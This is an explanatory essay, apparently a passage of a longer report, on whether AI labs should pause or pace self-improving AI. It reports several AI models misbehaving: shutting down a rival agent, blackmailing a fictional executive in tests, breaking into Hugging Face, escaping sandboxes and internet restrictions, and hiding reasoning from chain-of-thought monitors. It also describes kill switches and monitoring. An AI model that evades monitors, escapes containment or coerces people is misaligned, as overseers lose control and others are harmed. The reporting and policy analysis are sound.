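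Other species would be in a weaker position than people, since they have never had votes or wages. Governments protect forests and rivers mainly because enough people want them to. An economy that grew to serve machines would keep adding power stations, mines and data centres, while people who objected would have less and less influence.

### How dangerous present models are

Both routes require systems more capable than those of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it was very unlikely that any of them had severe misalignment, present in all situations, that it had failed to find. If one did, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe. The reassurance therefore rests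 mostly on the first two judgements, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic raised its frontier AI risk rating from "very low" in February to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one controlled test, several agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

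In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

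METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

Their reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself. A model that is safe because it is disposed to behave well, or because its developer can stop it, may still be safe when it becomes more capable, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance lasts only until a better model is built. Self-improvement is a way to build better models sooner.

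Newer models behave better in some tests that once caused alarm. In a 2025 experiment designed to leave the model few alternatives, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame reports that several later Claude models never did so in the same test. Anthropic cautioned that the models might have learned about the test beforehand, and that a good result there doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

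A better-behaved model can also do more damage in total. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's view that a model can be its best aligned so far and still have the most dangerous failures, because people give it more important work and supervise it less. If the failure rate falls tenfold while agents do a hundred times as much unsupervised work, the number of failures rises tenfold.

AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's agents have already beaten two human researchers on a small alignment problem, although their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People can still check such work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.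 If each generation helps people to align the next before they stop understanding the research, safety could keep up. But this requires the first automated safety researchers to be trustworthy, and a convincing wrong answer from them could be worse than no answer.

Superhuman skill may also stay narrow for years. A system that was brilliant at hacking but mediocre at running a mine or a power station would still need people to keep its chips working. Hacking is a worrying skill to come first, though, because agents use it to get out of their test environments. Chan and colleagues add that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow even a system that was superhuman at everything.

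## 2023 to 2026: the case that developers should hold back, and the replies

If present models are safe mainly because they can't do enough harm, developers have to decide whether to build better ones before anyone can reliably check their aims. People who want them to hold back take four main positions:

- Nobody should ever build superintelligence.
- Nobody should build it until scientists agree that it would be safe and the public agrees to it.
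- Developers should slow down now, alone if need be.
- Developers should slow down only if their rivals verifiably do the same.

The differences matter most to a lab whose rivals refuse to stop, because only the last position lets it carry on.

### From a six-month pause to a conditional one

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 that more than 31,000 people signed. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause covering all the main developers, and asked governments to impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would spend the time writing shared safety rules.

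The signers also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident they could manage the risks. But developers could easily still lack that confidence after six months. *Coordinated Pausing* ties pauses to test results instead. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question didn't define "sufficiently", which probably made it easier to agree.

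In October 2025 the institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed period, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 70,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, Hardin (2026) reports that the AI researcher Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's description leaves out the public support condition, which could block superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe.

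Some signatories would go further. The actor Stephen Fry argued that superintelligence is by definition a power people could neither understand nor control. If so, scientists could never truthfully call it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban that also covers the necessary computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they still seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

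The Statement is hard to apply to an intelligence explosion. Labs say they are building automated researchers, and a lab could deny that this counts as developing superintelligence. If automated researchers could produce superintelligence within months, a prohibition that applied only to the last step would probably come too late.

Anthropic took a more conditional position in June 2026, in an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because scaling up can't give models good judgement or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the research but people still choose its direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their successors. Anthropic thought the evidence pointed to the second, and was least certain about how alignment would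 turn out in the third. The models might solve alignment, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't, but today's rare failures might instead compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and that it expected to pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. These requirements are sensible for a treaty, but as one company's policy they mean that Anthropic would not have to pause if a single rival near the frontier did not verifiably do so.

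In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The signers, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Pachocki of OpenAI, didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Soares complained that they were playing down the danger. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz defended the mild wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how likely catastrophe was.

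Pachocki came closer to a promise to act alone in his September essay, *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had common safety standards. He wants those standards to become mandatory, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. But "as needed" leaves the decision to OpenAI, and the essay doesn't specify a test result that would lead the company to withhold scaling.

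Two days later, the wider public heard the argument from Jacob Coxon, 27, who had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Resigning from Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

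Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon gave no documents or examples of negligence to support his accusation and named no project that anyone could shut down. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what pressure to race would do later. His post is therefore weak evidence of past misconduct. But the case for holding back doesn't depend on past misconduct, because if Hubinger is right,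 a company could follow all its own rules and still be taking an enormous risk.

### Irreversible, imposed and unmeasured

The main reason for caution is that a developer who waits can still build the system after learning that it would be safe, while one who goes ahead may be unable to undo the result if the system proves unsafe. Waiting also causes irreversible losses, since people die in the meantime, but humanity and other species remain, and people can make the choice again.

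The risk would also fall on people who had no say in it. The 2023 letter said such decisions must not go to "unelected tech leaders", and Coxon thought the gamble shouldn't be launched "from a private company's Slack". People accept some risks imposed by others, such as being hit by a car. But a bad driver can't kill everyone, legislators set speed limits, and courts award compensation to the injured.

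In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that requiring consent from literally everyone would amount to a prohibition, and asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. No one has held a worldwide vote on this. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its Statement, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as 95 per cent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because a person can want more regulation without opposing superintelligence, or can be unsure. The 64 per cent is still a clear majority, though only in one country.

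Nobody knows the odds either. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Soares says experts are divided between estimates of 2 to 20 per cent and estimates above 90 per cent. He argues that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

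These numbers are judgements, and forecasts from inside the labs have failed before. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. But uncertainty about the odds doesn't make the risk small. Someone who thought the true figure equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent should act as if it were 50. They would also have a good reason to wait if a few years of research could show which figure was closer.

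### What a year of waiting is worth

Whether developers should hold back depends on how likely extinction is, how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, and how much good superintelligence would do by arriving earlier. A simple calculation shows how these three factors interact.

Suppose a superintelligence would prevent all further deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. About 8 billion people are alive today, and Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If we ignore births, launching today with a 10 per cent risk of extinction would leave 7.2 billion survivors on average.

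Waiting a year leaves about 7.94 billion people alive at the launch. If safety research during that year lowers the risk to 9 per cent, about 7.22 billion survive on average, so waiting saves about 24 million lives. If it lowers the risk only to 9.5 per cent, waiting leads to about 16 million more deaths.

| Risk if launched today | Risk after one year at which waiting breaks even | Proportion of the risk that a year must remove |
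|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none; even zero risk would not be enough | not possible |
| 1% | 0.23% | about 77% |
| 10% | 9.3% | about 7% |
| 50% | 49.6% | less than 1% |

People who think the risk is tiny can therefore oppose any delay without being callous. At Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than about a fourteenth of the risk. That is a modest requirement, but a year in which the labs learned nothing would not meet it.

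If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from about 0.7 of a percentage point to about 0.35. Someone who thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also rule out future generations or destroy other species, would wait a year for a reduction of only 0.07 of a point.

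It is harder to say how much a year would reduce the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model built around this unknown, with numbers based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model's example, a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way.

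In Gan's alternative, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same development path up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay the same development work takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the lab uses the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan assumes in the central case.

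Gan's result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. To keep the danger to roughly 1 per cent a month, safety knowledge has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip working on safety, so the total is about 17 months of the 30 the schedule allows. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the limit on danger and the deadline.

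The 8 per cent is an illustration, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The more useful lesson is that the value of a delay depends on what labs do with it. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A lab that stops improving its models and uses all its chips to serve customers postpones the second danger but learns nothing that would make the next model safer.

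The safety plan would also leave customers without service for the first two years, although over five years they would lose only 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received. A company that depends on revenue and investors could hardly adopt this plan voluntarily while its rivals kept selling.

Growing computing power can also make a delay more dangerous. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, warns of a "hardware overhang", in which chips accumulate while development is delayed and then allow a sudden jump in capabilities. Gan's lab uses the extra chips for safety and keeps to the original pace. A lab that used them to make up for lost time could cause a faster explosion than if it had never paused, so a useful pause needs rules for what happens when it ends.

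### The lives that earlier cures would save

In the calculation above, 62 million people die for each year of waiting. Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish the risk, now makes this objection at length. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. He calculates that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A launch with an extinction risk of x then gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 unless x is above about 97 per cent.

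The 97 per cent figure is so high mostly because the formula assumes a very large reward and compares building superintelligence now only with never building it, although developers could also wait. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would put the limit at 33 per cent.

When Bostrom allows for delay, his results are much closer to the views of people who want developers to hold back. Launching as soon as possible is usually best if the initial risk is low, but a delay of a few years is typically best if it is high. Waits are longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress, because rapid progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary, and waiting achieves little when progress is negligible. In his model, it is best never to launch if the risk is extremely high and there is no progress. Waits are also longer if people care less about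 years in the distant future, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

Bostrom thinks it would often be best for developers to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would let safety researchers study the most relevant systems. But an intelligence explosion might leave little time between the two stages, and developers would have to stop just when their rivals were most afraid of losing and their own models were hardest to oversee.

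Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, whereas *Astronomical Waste* counted everyone who might ever live and favoured very long delays. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and leaves the wider view for later work. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not defend this stance as correct, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. Häggström thinks policymakers will ignore such qualifications.

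Häggström also expects that most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. He may be wrong about a risk that small, especially for people who are seriously ill. But an average can make a bet look attractive even when nearly everyone would lose it. At a 95 per cent risk, Bostrom's average is 70 years, well above 40, even though everybody dies in 19 cases out of 20.

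Developers could also keep building some medical AI while delaying superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the Statement, wants rapid development of tools that cure diseases, without autonomous machines smarter than people. Such tools would probably save some of the 62 million people who die each year, which reduces the harm from waiting. Some harm would remain, because the tools might not be able to stop ageing. Superintelligence couldn't deliver every cure immediately either. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

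### Defence against other AI

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and they can do a lot of damage without a physical body. He expects some agents to pursue their own objectives, and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. Powerful, aligned AI could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection, including against engineered diseases.

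The argument for defence applies only to aligned models. A model that developers can't trust is another danger, and giving it access to power grids and hospitals so it can defend them would increase the harm it could do. The argument therefore supports building smarter models only as fast as developers can align them. Pachocki seems to agree, writing that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

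Much of the defensive work also depends more on using existing models widely than on building better ones. In the first weeks of a project to secure important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck had already moved from finding flaws to fixing them. A smarter model might write better fixes, but organisations would still have to test and install them.

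The argument is strongest if dangerous AI will arrive from elsewhere whatever the careful labs do. In that case, a defender two years behind the attackers might be useless. But if the leading labs slowed down together, the most capable attackers would also arrive later. McAleese makes a similar point about other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered organisms. Superintelligence could reduce these threats, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer, but delay still tends to lower the total risk if AI is the larger danger.

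### If one lab stops alone

Anthropic argues that a lab could pause by itself immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would mainly change which lab was ahead. If the new leader were less careful, the world could be less safe. Governments make the same argument about rival countries.

A pause by the leading developer alone might still help, because the frontier would not advance until another developer caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's labs all halted. The gap between two companies in one country could be much smaller, so a single lab's pause might delay progress by only weeks. The case for pausing depends on whether that delay would lower the risk by more than the change of leader would raise it.

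Labs are poor judges of that comparison. Coxon says that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If several labs each think they are the most careful, at most one of them is right. Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that worry about OpenAI and China sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia", which could help justify pushing ahead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. That may be the wrong model, because whether a lab does better by racing can depend on the risk of catastrophe and the value of winning. Suppose that sharing a safe future is worth 50 to a lab, winning the race is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. If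 its rival stops, the lab does better by racing only if the chance that racing causes a catastrophe is below 50 per cent. But if winning is worth only 55, even a 10 per cent chance makes racing the worse choice, since 90 per cent of 55 is 49.5.

A lab with the second set of values would gladly stop if it could be sure the others had stopped. It needs reliable verification more than punishments. Anthropic says it is in this position. A lab with the first set would cheat even on an agreement it had wanted, so a government would also have to enforce the agreement. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of lab is which, because both would describe themselves the same way.

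The lack of an agreement also doesn't excuse everything a lab does, since it can stop a particular training run, give more of its chips to safety research, or publish its test results without waiting for anyone. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing personally, treats restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in safety and ways to evaluate risk. A lab can work on safety and risk evaluation while it tries to negotiate restraint.

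### Warnings that protect a lead

Since the 2023 letter, critics have distrusted the motives behind calls for restraint. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis pointed out that a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI while other companies caught up, including some whose employees had signed the letter.

By 2026 the leading AI companies were themselves giving the warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published its June essay. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

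Jeremy Howard objected when Anthropic announced that its newest models would secretly give less effective help to people developing frontier AI, while Anthropic went on using its best model for that purpose. In comments that Willison reproduced, Howard argued that this would advance the frontier and widen Anthropic's lead. He said that a lab that really wanted to slow self-improvement would stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everybody else use it. Anthropic withdrew the hidden restrictions after an outcry from researchers.

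Under Howard's rule, a lab in second place could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, so the rule would not "by definition" stop the frontier from advancing, as he said it would. The new leader would then have to stop, and the old one could start again. The rule might still slow progress, and it would prevent one company from keeping the benefits to itself. Howard prefers opening self-improvement up to everyone over any slowdown. That would spread power more widely, but it would also create more places where something could go wrong.

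Spinellis feared that a pause would let followers catch up, whereas Howard feared that the leader would get further ahead. Both could be right, because they have different restraints in mind. If developers may not train models above a certain capability, followers can catch up by reaching that limit. If the rules cover only releasing models, or what outsiders can do with them, the leader can go on improving its models in private. A fair pause would therefore have to cover internal use too.

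Some of the people warning about AI have little to gain from rules that keep out competitors. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still has shares in OpenAI. Hinton and Bengio don't run frontier labs. A company with a selfish reason to warn may also be telling the truth. Suspicion about motives is a good reason to have outsiders check the evidence and write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

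### Why they keep building

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. In a personal post that Nolan quotes, Marks says companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon gives a similar account of Anthropic but thinks many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

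Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier", which the company believes it must do to influence how AI turns out. He adds that he doesn't think researchers should collectively accelerate this work greatly, at least in the short term. His position is consistent, but it could justify OpenAI doing almost anything its rivals were doing, and influence is useful only if the company eventually uses some of it to slow down.

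Pachocki also argues that progress in safety has come from progress in AI. Training models on human feedback made early assistants better behaved, and reasoning models gave researchers a written chain of thought to monitor. This is a good reason to do safety research on capable models, but a weaker reason to build the next ones quickly, because he also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring the chain of thought. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

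The labs also have a financial reason not to hold back. In a video for investors in November 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that discoveries that get more from each chip gave the company a competitive advantage that was "hard to replicate". He expected those discoveries to come faster as Anthropic approached recursive self-improvement, with Claude eventually making them by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had said that recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

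The labs' fears may still be sincere, since people often take part in competitions that they would like someone else to stop. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

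## 2024 to 2026: attempts to pause, pace or ban self-improving AI

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule also covered building new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to the kind of self-improvement that labs are now pursuing. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the agreement.

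The red line had no legal force, and the signers didn't define approval. That hardly mattered in 2024, when AI could do only small pieces of research. By August 2026, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision. Whether this crossed the red line is debatable, because people still approved the work but gave very little help.

### OpenAI's two pauses

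After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI acted because of the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework.

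The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. The company did not report halting pretraining, and it continued smaller runs to test its safeguards. But its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement, and many jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff were supposed to pause the work if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

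In September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused some training, testing and other use of its most capable models.

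OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, so the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) presented the two together. OpenAI later gave the chatbot episode as the reason for the pause. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the pause began on 20 September and training resumed on 1 October.

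Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its agents try to break out of their research environments. Some used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

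*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central off switch that OpenAI has since built. Every research job needs permission from a system called Control Room before a model generates output, and if Control Room breaks down, no job gets permission. Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds of an instruction. The switch would have removed only part of the delay in September, because the 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring system gives that instruction.

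The two pauses show that a leading lab will sometimes stop expensive work when no law requires it. But OpenAI paused more to fix its containment and monitoring than to hold back from self-improvement, and it resumed once it was satisfied with them, although no one had solved alignment. The pauses were also short. If software efficiency triples every year, a complete halt of 11 days leaves it about 3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

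Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need a similar pause because its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November it had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

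Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of both companies were by then discussing whether to keep future models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones, though neither company had announced a general halt. Keeping models inside the labs would not by itself slow self-improvement, because the models could still help build their successors.

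### A speed limit and a ceiling

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive asks for a law that would slow AI development (Amodei, 2026). He thinks that pausing it would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies would have to assess risks before training models or using them internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Regulators could block training or use if a model's abilities rose past set limits without matching improvements in safety.

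His most specific proposal would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help build a more capable one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away.

The wait would set a minimum time between generations, which matters most when the other steps are fast. Suppose better software has cut training to two weeks, and each new model is twice as efficient as the one that helped build it. In a year, a lab could complete about three and a half generations with a 90-day wait, raising efficiency about 11-fold, or 13 generations with a 14-day wait, raising it about 8,000-fold.

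InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try out a 14-day wait voluntarily. That is a reasonable length for an experiment, and at today's pace it would probably make little difference. But in the situation that worries people most, it would allow hundreds of times as much progress in a year as the 90-day wait Amodei wants in law. During either wait, a lab could still do research with its previous model.

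A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too advanced for them to understand. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

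Altman and Brockman would measure ability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Labs already use this measure, and it is hard to improve by memorising a few benchmark questions. But OpenAI's Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between labs and leave out gains from step-by-step reasoning, which has brought some of the largest recent improvements. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much better at research.

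### Two bills in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence in the United States. It would also halt all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had clear safety rules and a way to review models. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

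Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, according to their statement from that day, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the date as 3 September. But that day's press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text wasn't out yet.

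Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as any system that could match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that programs, translates and drafts contracts as well as most professionals might already qualify. The later version requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, so it is less likely to cover existing models. A court would still have to decide whether "human" means a typical person or the best expert, which matters because today's models outperform a typical person at far more tasks than they do the best expert.

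A system would also count as superintelligence if it were capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, whatever its aims. This criterion addresses the real danger, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. A lab might also discover that a system meets it only after training the system, and so after breaking the law. The temporary pause is therefore the part of the bill more likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement in particular and would halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

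Some current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed Sanders's bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It had still not passed at the end of November. Casar recommended it as a better answer than Amodei's, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda there, according to its *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. President Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

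Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models from recursively improving themselves, or changing their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency has approved the activity. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), the agency would also license the training and use of frontier models and put independent auditors inside every frontier lab.

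The criminal penalties in Khanna's bill would apply to employees who disable safeguards, activity logs or kill switches, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. It is easier to prove that someone did one of these things than that they built something superintelligent. As of the end of September, Khanna had shared a summary of the bill and planned to introduce it.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long |
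|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and help | no end date |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | permanently |
| Sanders and Casar | All advanced AI development | until a new department has rules in place |
| Khanna | AI that recursively improves itself or changes its own controls | until safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| Amodei | Using a new frontier model to build a better one | 60 to 90 days |
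| Altman and Brockman | Models that exceed agreed limits on ability | until the developer shows adequate safeguards |

### Tools to prepare in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to monitor, slow and stop automated AI research before they need them, but don't call for a ban or an immediate pause. They want this done in advance because, by their growth calculation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, a period legislators can easily spend passing one law.

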